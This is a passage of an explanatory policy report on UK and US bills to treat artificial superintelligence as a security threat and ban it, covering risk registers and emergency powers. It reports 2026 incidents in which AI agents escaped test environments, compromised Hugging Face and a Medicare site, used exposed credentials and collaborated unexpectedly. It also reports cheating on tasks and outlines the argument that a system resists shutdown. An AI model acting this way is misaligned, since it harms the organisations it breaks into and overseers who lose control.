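# National laws to recognise advanced AI as a security threat and to ban its development

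## Recognition, prohibition and the bills now proposed

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that would exceed human ability across most fields. No developer claims to have built it, although some of the largest AI companies are openly trying to. Campaigners and some legislators want governments to treat it as a danger to the state, comparable to nuclear or chemical weapons, and to ban anyone from building it. In September 2026, members of the UK Parliament and the US Congress introduced bills that would do this. Neither bill has become law or has its government's support.

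A government can recognise a threat, control an activity or prohibit it, and can do any one of these without the others. Recognition is an official statement by a parliament or government that something is a threat, and it may have no legal effect. Control leaves the activity lawful but attaches conditions, such as requiring a developer to get a licence, report its test results or switch a system off when a minister orders it. Prohibition makes the activity unlawful, and no permit can authorise it. A pause is a prohibition that ends on a set date or when some condition is met.

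British politics has recent examples of each. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, has warned of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, based a question to ministers on that warning in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). The warning comes close to recognition, and it changed nobody's legal duties. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has proposed a control measure that would let ministers direct data centres in the UK to shut down during an AI emergency, which the campaign group ControlAI describes in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Sobel's later bill on superintelligence is a prohibition. In a speech carried by Westminster Brief, a peer asked the government for recognition and prohibition as separate steps, first publicly acknowledging that superintelligence threatens humanity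 with extinction, then preventing its development in the UK.

Recognition can still matter where it has no legal force. *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security*, a 2026 commentary in the Jakarta Post, predicts that ministers will accept higher economic costs once they see a technology as a security matter, and will lose patience with voluntary promises. Companies would then have to deal with defence and intelligence officials as well as technology regulators. Events in Britain partly bore this out in the autumn of 2026, when the prime minister took personal charge of the subject, though he did not go on to support a ban.

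### Training, compute and automated AI research

Developers produce an AI model by training it. They run data through a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and repeatedly make small changes to the weights until the output is closer to what they want. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, developers have to test the model to learn what it can do, and tests miss some capabilities. This complicates a ban, since a company may not find out that a system is forbidden until after it has built it.

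An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

Compute can mean the calculations done in training or the stock of specialised chips that can do them, and the two main bills differ on which they use. In ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind the UK measure, compute means chip capacity, and suppliers would have to keep records of who gets it. The US bill counts operations and, as Landes explains in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, would pause work on systems whose training takes more than 10^25 of them. One chip sustaining 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to perform that many, while 10,000 such chips would take less than twelve days.

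Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do much of the work of designing and training further AI systems. If people no longer did any of that work, each generation of models could build the next, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. This worries legislators because it could shorten the time between a warning sign and a system that nobody can stop. ControlAI's draft would ban automated AI research outright as one of several "precursors", which are capabilities, resources or research aims that a law restricts because its drafters think they lead to superintelligence.

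### The security case and the incidents of 2026

The argument about loss of control runs roughly as follows. Developers cannot at present guarantee that a model will pursue the goals they intended. A system with almost any goal has some reason to avoid being switched off and to gain access, money and computing power, because these help it reach that goal. As long as people are better than the system at hacking, persuading and planning, they can catch and correct it. A superintelligent system would be better at all three, so the usual safeguards would fail when they mattered most. Sobel summarised the argument's starting point in the Commons, saying that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", as quoted by Pinsent Masons in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

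The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, holds a more guarded version of this view. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026 that the institute thinks AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, but is not certain of this (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

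Until the summer of 2026, most of the argument rested on theory and laboratory demonstrations. Then agents under test broke into other people's systems. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes the two main disclosures. OpenAI announced in July that its models had escaped an environment meant to test their hacking ability and compromised the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It later found that the models had also used exposed credentials on other public services. A second Mondaq article, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, reports that the agents also collaborated in ways their creators had not anticipated.

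Anthropic, a rival developer, then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had reached the internet and compromised three organisations. This happened because Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other about whether the test environment was closed, not because the models had set out to escape it. Another case became public in September. An OpenAI agent had broken into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June and read non-public files, as Global News reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

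These cases are good evidence that existing agents will cross boundaries in pursuit of a task, and that their developers sometimes find out late. But none of these systems was superintelligent, and people contained them. Someone could accept all these facts and still reject the ban because they think better test environments would have prevented the break-ins. AISI's research on what it calls cheating, in which a model breaks the rules of its task, counts somewhat against that argument. Mondaq summarises the institute's concern that cheating may become harder to detect, and more damaging, as models improve.

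Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In a post that Mondaq quotes, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at above 10 per cent. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the median answer for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5 per cent. Some prominent researchers think the danger is negligible. Researchers have no agreed method for estimating these probabilities, so the numbers are best read as reports of how worried informed people are.

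Legislators can take a position on the bills without settling the question of extinction. The UK draft defines superintelligence by its capacity to seriously damage national security, which is a much lower bar. The more important questions are whether such a system is likely to arrive soon, whether tests and safeguards could make it safe, and whether a ban in one country would do much to change when it arrives or how safe it is.

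### The UK bill

ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the UK bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the measure as a first step towards an international agreement. ControlAI published the proposed text on 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and Sobel introduced the bill in the House of Commons the next day. In the preceding months, he had written an article for PoliticsHome that described his proposed power to shut down data centres as necessary but limited. He argued that the deeper problem was what to do about systems more capable than the safety engineers who oversee them.

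Parliament lists the measure as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, but ControlAI's draft has "Security" in the title. The wording and numbering that Sobel introduced may also differ from ControlAI's draft of May 2026. In that draft, clause 7 makes it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and clause 9 covers deploying or operating it. Clause 12 requires compute suppliers designated by ministers to keep a register of their customers. Clause 13 requires ministers to prescribe precautions against improvements in AI's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money, and develop dangerous technology such as weapons. Clause 14 bans automated AI research. The bill therefore combines prohibition with a good deal of regulation, much of which would fall on companies that do not intend to build superintelligence.

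Three days after the introduction, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking for his support. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) lists among them 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, and politicians from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. They also want Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international ban. The range of parties is unusual for a bill of this kind, but the signatories are a small fraction of the two Houses, which have well over a thousand members.

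The government replied that the bill was "not the right approach". But on the day the bill was introduced, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks. The government had been less definite in October 2025, when a member of the Lords asked whether it had assessed the risk that superintelligence poses to national security. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about it, but that ministers had to take the possibility seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A month after the bill appeared, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that could not agree on how far its AI rules should go or which risks they should address.

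By the end of November Burnham had a firmer line. He told MPs that AI which builds itself without human control was bringing the world to "a dangerous tipping point", and he announced a Cabinet committee on AI with himself in the chair. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four guardrails that he wants other countries to accept in a "Manchester Compact" during the G20 year:

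- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement does not mention Sobel's bill. Burnham has come close to recognising the threat, but he proposes to control AI rather than ban it. A supporter of the ban could reply that the first guardrail already implies a ban, because people by definition cannot step in once a system is able to overpower the authorities. Burnham has not drawn that conclusion. His policy depends on developers and inspectors finding ways to keep very capable systems correctable. To accept the case for the bill, one has to doubt that they will do so in time.

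The bill has poor prospects for procedural reasons. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech proposing a new law but does not guarantee the bill any time for debate afterwards. Bills of this type compete for time on a limited number of Fridays. If a bill's second reading (the first full debate on its principle) does not begin before 2.30 p.m., the bill can go forward that day only if no MP objects, and government whips routinely object.

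Sobel's bill was scheduled for its second reading on 13 November 2026, twelfth on a list of 28 private members' bills for that day, according to UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026). Even the first bill on the list, on planning permission for second homes, stalled, and its sponsor said ministers had blocked it, ABC Money reported in *Second-home planning bill stalls at second reading* (2026). It is unclear what happened to Sobel's bill, but it very probably made no progress, given its place on the list and the government's opposition.

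To become law, the bill would need the government to adopt it, or at least to give it time in the Commons and drop its objection. It would then have to pass a committee, the remaining Commons stages and the House of Lords before the parliamentary session ends, when any unfinished private member's bill lapses. Labour has a large Commons majority, so most of the difficulty would disappear if Burnham changed his mind. Supporters could also try to attach parts of the scheme to a government bill already before Parliament. Sobel has urged the Lords to add his shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, although Mondaq reports that the government has also rejected a "kill switch".

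### The US bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the companion bill, H.R. 10538, in the House the same week. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a federal system of testing and review is working. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would run that system. Violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Global News reported that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, issued a statement backing the bill.

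The White House opposes binding rules of any kind, and Executive Order 14409 reflects that position. The day before Sanders introduced his bill, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". Earlier in September he had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Landes describes an administration that sees advanced AI as a contest with China and prefers voluntary commitments from companies. The administration therefore objects partly on principle and partly because it believes a ban at home would give a rival the lead. Sanders and Casar's bill addresses the second objection with provisions for international cooperation, but those depend on a president willing to negotiate.

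Both bills are in committee and will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sanders and Casar, or other members, would then have to reintroduce them under new numbers in the next Congress. To become law, each bill would need a majority in the House. In the Senate it would need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, unless senators changed that rule, and then a simple majority to pass. Trump would have to sign it, or two-thirds of those voting in each chamber would have to override his veto. At full attendance, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators.

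In September, Pinsent Masons judged the proposal unlikely to gain traction, partly because Republicans controlled Congress. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. If so, sympathetic committee chairs could give the bill hearings and perhaps a vote, which it had little hope of before. But Democrats went into the election with 47 senators, counting the two independents who sit with them, and would have needed to gain 13 seats to reach the Senate's 60-vote threshold on their own. The bill will almost certainly need Republican votes in the Senate, and many more of them to override a veto from Trump, whose term runs until January 2029.

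A Democratic majority is not a majority for a ban either. After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause, regulation and a permanent prohibition, but colleagues who want regulation may not want the other two. Voters decided on data centre measures in about 45 local ballots, and roughly 33 restrictive measures passed, but as Landes points out, those campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

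## Recognising a threat formally: motions, risk registers and statutes

Neither bill is likely to pass soon, so some supporters of a ban are asking governments to start by officially stating that superintelligence is a threat. A parliament or government can do this in several ways, some of which give officials far more to do than others. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Form | Who adopts it | How fast | What it obliges anyone to do | How it ends |
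| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parliamentary motion | One chamber, by majority | Days or weeks, once someone secures debating time | Nothing in law | The chamber reverses it or, more often, ministers ignore it |
| Entry in a risk register or security strategy | Ministers and officials, without a vote | Months or years, depending on when the next edition is due | Officials plan for the risk | The next edition omits it |
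| Finding in a statute | The whole legislature | Usually months | Nothing, unless another clause attaches a consequence | Repeal or amendment |
| Statutory duty to assess and report | The whole legislature | Months for the law, then often a year or more for the first report | A minister or agency must produce the report, and a court may be able to enforce this | Repeal or amendment, though officials can also weaken it by reporting late or saying little |

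None of these is the same as declaring a legal emergency, which can give ministers powers they do not normally have.

### The climate emergency motion of 2019

On 1 May 2019, the House of Commons approved a motion declaring "an environment and climate emergency". The Labour opposition proposed it on a day when opposition parties choose the subject for debate, and Theresa May's Conservative government let it pass without a vote. The motion cited the UN climate panel's finding that global emissions must reach net zero by around 2050 to keep warming within 1.5°C. It called on the government to reach net zero before 2050 and to present proposals within six months for restoring nature and reducing waste.

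The motion did not bind the government, because a resolution of the Commons alone cannot change the law, as the courts established in Stockdale v Hansard (1839). It gave ministers no new powers or money and placed no duty on companies that emit carbon. A minister who disregarded it risked criticism in Parliament but not a lawsuit.

The UK had a binding net-zero target eight weeks later, but the motion had less influence on it than the timing suggests. The Climate Change Act 2008 already required the government to cut emissions by at least 80 per cent from 1990 levels by 2050. It also let ministers amend that percentage by order if climate science or international policy had changed, provided they took advice from the Committee on Climate Change, an independent advisory body. Ministers had asked for this advice in October 2018, more than six months before the motion. The committee recommended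 a 100 per cent cut the day after the Commons debate, in a report it must have largely finished beforehand. Both Houses approved the order in June, and it took effect on the 27th. In substance, the order replaced "80%" with "100%". Ministers kept the 2050 date, although the Commons had asked for an earlier one.

The motion may have helped by showing ministers that a tougher target would meet little resistance. But they could act so quickly only because a law Parliament had passed eleven years earlier let them tighten the existing target. The UK has no AI-specific legislation, according to a House of Lords Library briefing, so a minister responding to a motion on superintelligence would have no existing target or limit to tighten. The government would have to pass a new law or find a way to use its existing security powers.

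Later events again showed the difference in legal force between the motion and the Act. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's net-zero strategy breached the 2008 Act, partly because ministers had not properly explained to Parliament how their policies would add up to the required cuts. The court gave them until March 2023 to produce a new report. In September 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak delayed the planned ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035. His opponents could quote the emergency motion, which was still on the record, but they could not use it to force him to reverse the delay.

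### AI in the UK's risk documents

The UK government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it called the National Risk Register. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) explains how the government assesses each risk. A lead department owns the risk, estimates its likelihood and impact, and writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Expert panels with independent chairs then review the work. The department is also responsible for making sure there are plans to respond and recover.

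An entry in the register has more effect than a motion because it assigns work to a particular part of government. Emergency services and councils can also use it for the local risk assessments that the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires of them. But the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* calls the register a planning tool. It helps people prepare for events such as floods and cyber attacks but does not restrict anyone who might cause them.

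Tech Monitor reported that AI first appeared in the register in 2023. The UK Government classes it as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Acute risks, such as floods and terrorist attacks, happen at a particular time and need an emergency response. The government's fullest treatment of AI is in its *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025, which covers 26 risks. The AI entry covers biased decisions, disinformation, job losses, cyber attacks and the possible use of AI to design bioweapons. It acknowledges that progress in AI may outpace safety measures, but does not mention people losing control of an AI system.

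In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not commit to including them. In his answer, published by Parallel Parliament, he said that AI was already in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* and that the technology department's own AI risk register included such scenarios. So part of the government had formally recognised the risk, but not in the document that hospitals, utilities and local planners use.

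The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, contains 95 risks, counting linked scenarios. Seven are new, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water systems and the police. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) discusses AI both as a chronic risk and as a way to launch cyber attacks faster and more easily. Loss of control is not among the new or most significant risks the guide describes. The classified assessment may contain more, since the government leaves some sensitive scenarios out of the public version. About a week after the register was published, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

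The chronic label fits only some of the ways people could lose control of AI. The Lords Library briefing distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people gradually stop supervising systems that are too fast or too opaque to follow, from active loss of control, in which a system undermines supervision. Passive loss is a chronic risk by the government's definition. But an AI agent that escaped and disabled a hospital network would cause an acute emergency, and planners would need a scenario for it.

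Officials would have some trouble writing one. They estimate the likelihood of malicious threats over two years and of other risks over five, and it isn't obvious which period suits an attack that no person ordered. A low probability would not rule the scenario out, because the register's lowest band covers likelihoods below 0.2 per cent. But officials would still need some evidence for choosing a band, and the method might exclude human extinction as too extreme. A more modest scenario, such as a runaway agent disrupting public services for a week, would be much easier to assess, and the 2026 incidents provide some evidence for it.

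A national security strategy covers more ground in less detail. The government writes it and does not need Parliament's approval. The current one, the UK Government's *National Security Strategy 2025*, dates from June 2025. According to the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, it highlights "serious and novel security risks" from AI as well as huge opportunities. When ministers presented it to the Commons, they spoke of embedding national security in the AI agenda (Westminster Brief, *National Security Strategy*). The government designed the strategy to last for the whole Parliament (techUK, *National Security Strategy sets out new government spending commitments*). To recognise superintelligence in it before the next Parliament, ministers would have to reopen the document or publish a supplement. They could do either without legislation, and their successors could also remove the passage without legislation.

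### MI5's warning and the Lords

The head of a security agency can put a threat on the official record by giving a speech. Sir Ken McCallum, MI5's director general, did this on 16 October 2025, when he raised autonomous AI in his annual speech on threats to the UK. He said that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios and that AI might never "mean" people harm, but that it would be "reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm". He added that MI5 and its partners needed to think now about what defending the country might involve in later years.

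Lord Fairfax's debate on this warning in the Lords in January 2026 was a question for short debate, in which peers speak and a minister replies but the House does not vote. The House therefore neither endorsed nor rejected McCallum's view. The government had already acknowledged the risk in guarded terms. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote in December that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". In an answer on Parallel Parliament in March, he said the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid AI progress.

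According to the Library's briefing for peers, experts agreed that existing systems could not undermine human control but disagreed about when, if ever, that might change. This was a fair summary in December 2025, but it is less reassuring after the OpenAI incident seven months later. The agent was reportedly outside its test area for a week before the company realised (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*).

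McCallum went further in his next annual speech, on 13 October 2026. He described the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and said that humans had never faced "an actor which is smarter than we are". LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that he gave bioweapons the most weight among the ways people could misuse AI. He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, which will draw on the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. It will assess AI threats using intelligence from all sources and "separate the bluster from the realities", as Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) quotes him.

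In twelve months, MI5 went from saying it should think about the problem to having a unit that could work on it, and it did not need a motion or an Act to do so. The centre will probably spend much of its time on terrorists, criminals and hostile states, because those are the AI threats its parent body already deals with.

### Findings and duties in statute

Legislators can recognise a threat in law through a "finding", a statement of what they believe to be true. Bills in the US Congress often open with a list of findings. Courts may use them to work out what Congress intended, but they do not by themselves require anyone to act.

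Statutory findings are less common in British law, but the Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act 2024 shows that Parliament can use one to counter a Supreme Court ruling. The Court had ruled that asylum seekers sent to Rwanda faced a real risk of being returned to danger. The Act stated Parliament's judgement that Rwanda was safe, and this finding had legal force because the Act also required ministers, officials and courts to treat Rwanda as safe. Parliament repealed the Act in 2025, after a change of government.

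Sobel's bill also gives recognition a legal use, because it includes the threat to national security in its definition of superintelligence. If the bill passed, a court would have to decide whether a particular system met that definition, which could be hard, but not whether superintelligence in general was dangerous.

A duty to assess and report obliges the government to keep returning to a subject. The most relevant example is the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, sponsored by Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat. Congress passed it that December as part of the annual defence bill, a common way to pass small measures. The Act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It defines global catastrophic risk more broadly, as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation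 at the global scale.

The Act gave the Secretary of Homeland Security, working with the Federal Emergency Management Agency, a year to report to Congress on both kinds of risk over the next 30 years. The report had to estimate likelihood and consequences separately where feasible. Congress listed the threats to cover, including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, and sudden climate change. AI fell under a general heading for emerging technologies. The Act also required a plan for protecting civilians after a catastrophe and an exercise to test it.

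RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published the resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. The report has a separate chapter on AI. RAND concluded that AI could make other catastrophes worse, including pandemics and nuclear war, and could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure. It also considered the possibility that people would lose power to AI systems. It gave no firm probability for an AI catastrophe because the evidence was too uncertain.

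No federal limit on AI development followed. Less than three months after RAND published the assessment, Trump returned to office and revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The 2022 Act did not prevent this, because it required officials to study catastrophes and plan for surviving them but gave them no power over the companies whose work might cause one. It also called for a new assessment only every ten years, which is far too slow for AI.

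The Climate Change Act is better designed to keep pressure on a government. Its independent committee reports to Parliament every year on progress towards the targets, and ministers have to publish a response. Parliament could similarly require AISI to report each year on how close developers are to superintelligence, and ministers to reply by a deadline. Sobel's proposed shutdown power already includes a duty to report on the causes of AI emergencies. But AISI would need more independence. In January 2025, the government said it planned to establish the institute in statute. Without a founding law, the institute depends on ministers for its remit, and the following month they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute.

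### The campaign for recognition

ControlAI's parliamentary campaign began in late 2024 with a short statement for legislators to sign. It opens by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chiefs have called for action on extinction risk. It then praises specialised AI for science and medicine, and says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by asking the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. It does not ask for a ban, which has probably made it easier to sign.

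The most detailed account of the campaign comes from lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, and they declare this as a conflict of interest. They counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three ControlAI staff had worked on the UK campaign. They started with no parliamentary contacts and held more than 160 meetings. Nearly half of the politicians they met who were not already supporters signed afterwards. ControlAI names Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among the supporters.

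This is fast recruitment for such an unfamiliar subject. Still, the 93 at Westminster are well under a tenth of its members, and most of them have no say in what the government does. lgonza and the co-author went through just over a year of ministers' published diaries and found at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry or its supporters, compared with about one with ControlAI.

Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, leads the effort to turn these signatures into official recognition. She told Ahmed that success would mean the government formally recognising superintelligent AI as a national and global security threat, "with guardrails put in place". She also wanted serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, because the country depends on American and Chinese models. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary who has also backed the campaign, argues instead that a state keeps its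 sovereignty over AI only if people remain in control of it. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the defence think tank RUSI, he calls on the government to treat superintelligence as an unprecedented security threat, prohibit it in the UK and then build an international coalition to do the same.

### Whether recognition changes policy

Recognition does seem to help put a subject on the political agenda. Lord Fairfax drew on McCallum's 2025 speech for a question that ministers had to answer. Two of the MPs who signed ControlAI's statement, John McDonnell on the left of Labour and Sir Desmond Swayne on the right of the Conservatives, later co-sponsored Sobel's shutdown amendment. A small commitment can help organisers find the people who will make a larger one. Mondaq similarly says that MPs often use private members' bills to draw attention to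 an issue when they have little hope of changing the law.

It is harder to show that the campaign changed government policy. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported that in December 2025, when the campaign had just over 100 supporters, the technology department was still replying that existing rules covered AI. By the following autumn the government sounded quite different. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported that Burnham had given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table and agreed in the Commons that AI "poses risks to our national security". But between those dates the prime minister had changed, and AI agents had broken into several organisations. Either event could explain the change better than the few dozen supporters the campaign had gained.

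Climate campaigns give a longer record. Friends of the Earth launched its Big Ask campaign in May 2005, and 412 MPs eventually signed an early day motion supporting it. MPs use these motions to register an opinion, and the Commons hardly ever debates them. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became the Climate Change Act in November 2008. So a motion with no legal force can contribute to a major law. But the Big Ask also called for a specific law, and it had the backing of a coalition of more than 100 organisations and around 200,000 people who wrote to their MPs. Zero Hour, a smaller campaign that started after the 2019 emergency declaration, won the support of 246 MPs and peers for a further climate and nature bill, but the bill had not become law after more than five years. This suggests that recognising an emergency does not make the next step much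 easier.

The effect on budgets is also mixed. In November 2023, Britain and the other countries at its AI Safety Summit signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged substantial risks from losing control of AI. The declaration was not binding, but the British government launched the institute that became AISI at the same summit. Three years later Burnham based his warning to MPs on AISI's research. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI had found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months. In this case the government funded research when it recognised the risk, and the findings made ministers more worried.

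Unlike Britain, the United States has had a statutory definition of existential risk since 2022. Yet its counterpart to Britain's AISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. The sitting government's willingness to spend seems to matter more than whether the threat appears in a statute.

Critics who call recognition symbolic can also cite promises that went further than recognition but still produced no law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech repeated the commitment that July. By the end of 2025 the government had published no such legislation. In October 2026, Narayan called Britain's dependence on foreign AI "a question of national security" and promised to legislate wherever necessary. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*,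 Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI research organisation, replied that the accompanying plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

AISI's access to models is a practical test of this criticism. The institute evaluates models only with the developers' agreement. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, and the institute later regained early access to major US models. Ministers had described advanced AI as a serious risk for three years but still had no general right to inspect it.

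Ministers may also use recognition as a substitute for action, because a declaration takes little effort and lets them say they have responded. This risk is a reason to attach a duty to recognition, such as publishing an assessment by a deadline. It would justify opposing recognition altogether only if campaigners would otherwise put the same effort into something more likely to succeed.

Recognition can also move the subject out of public view. International relations scholars call presenting an issue as a security threat "securitisation". Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who set out the theory in *Security* (1998), warned that securitisation can take decisions out of normal politics. In Britain some of the secrecy is automatic, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts material that comes from or relates to MI5. The public could therefore learn less about AI risks from the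 new MI5 centre than from AISI, which publishes much of its research. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how AI could help make a pathogen would itself be dangerous. But legislators who are considering a ban need to see evidence about whether developers can control their systems.

The objection about military competition is more serious. A government may call AI a security matter because it fears building something nobody can control, which is a reason to stop, or because it fears that a rival will build it first, which is a reason to speed up. British officials express both fears. McCallum spoke of an actor that could out-think people, and in the same speech he said that the UK had to keep its "capability edge" over its enemies. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* warns that an AI arms race could make international agreement harder. Trump opposes a ban partly because he fears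 that China would take the lead.

Careful wording can reduce the problem. ControlAI's statement describes superintelligent systems as the threat, whoever builds them, so it gives no support to building one first. Darren Jones presented the July risk register to Parliament as a Cabinet Office minister. In September, after leaving the government, he also named superintelligence in a letter to the prime minister and the heads of the UN and the OECD. But he asked for a treaty on its "regulated and safe development", so even a precise description of the danger does not commit anyone to a ban. A vaguer declaration that AI is a matter of national security would justify a larger British AI programme at least as well as it would justify Sobel's bill.

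## What security and emergency laws already allow

A government that recognises advanced AI as a threat might be able to act without a new law. Britain and the United States both have statutes on emergencies, exports, foreign investment and military supply, and in 2026 the US government used some of them against an AI company. But very few of these laws would let a government stop a company from training a model in its own data centre. The UK has one emergency power that probably would, for about a month at a time, if ministers could show that the danger was close. The US federal government has no equivalent power and would have to stretch laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

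### Emergency regulations in the UK

Part 2 of the UK's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets the government make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, without asking Parliament first. The King normally makes them on ministers' advice, through an Order in Council. The prime minister or another senior minister can make them alone if arranging the order would cause serious delay. Emergency regulations can do nearly anything an Act of Parliament can, including banning an activity, confiscating property and overriding other laws. They cannot amend the Human Rights Act, ban strikes or introduce conscription.

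The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the UK's security. Damage to human welfare must involve at least one listed harm, such as loss of life, damage to property, or disruption to health services, communications, or supplies of money, food, water or energy. These harms can have any cause, so an AI agent that disabled hospitals or payment systems could create an emergency. A system that threatened only national security would not qualify, because the security part of the definition is limited to war and terrorism. Ministers who wanted to stop a training run would therefore have to argue that it threatened harms such as deaths or disrupted services.

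They would also have to be satisfied that the emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, that the regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it, and that the need is urgent. Each provision must be appropriate for that purpose, "in due proportion" to the emergency and compatible with human rights law.

For AI, the hardest of these tests to meet is whether an emergency is "about to occur". Training a large model takes weeks or months, and the worst harms might come only after the developer had finished the model and given it access to other systems. Ministers could argue that the training run is the dangerous situation. The incidents of 2026 somewhat support this argument, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test and not while customers were using them. But a judge would expect evidence about the specific run, and general warnings about superintelligence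 would probably not be enough.

Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and in any case 30 days after ministers made them. Ministers can then make new regulations, but these must meet the same tests. A government could in theory renew a ban on a training run every month for years, though with each renewal it would be harder to argue that the need was too urgent for ordinary legislation.

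Emergency regulations can create only minor offences, which magistrates try, with a maximum penalty of three months in prison and a fine. The fine no longer has an upper limit in England and Wales, so it could hurt a company, but the prison term is far below the life sentence in ControlAI's draft. The power over property would be more useful to ministers. They could use it to have officials take control of the chips or to order an electricity supplier to disconnect the site.

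It is unclear whether this would survive a legal challenge. The government did not use Part 2 even during the covid-19 pandemic, relying instead on public health law and a new Act, so judges have had little chance to interpret the conditions.

### Deals and exports in the UK

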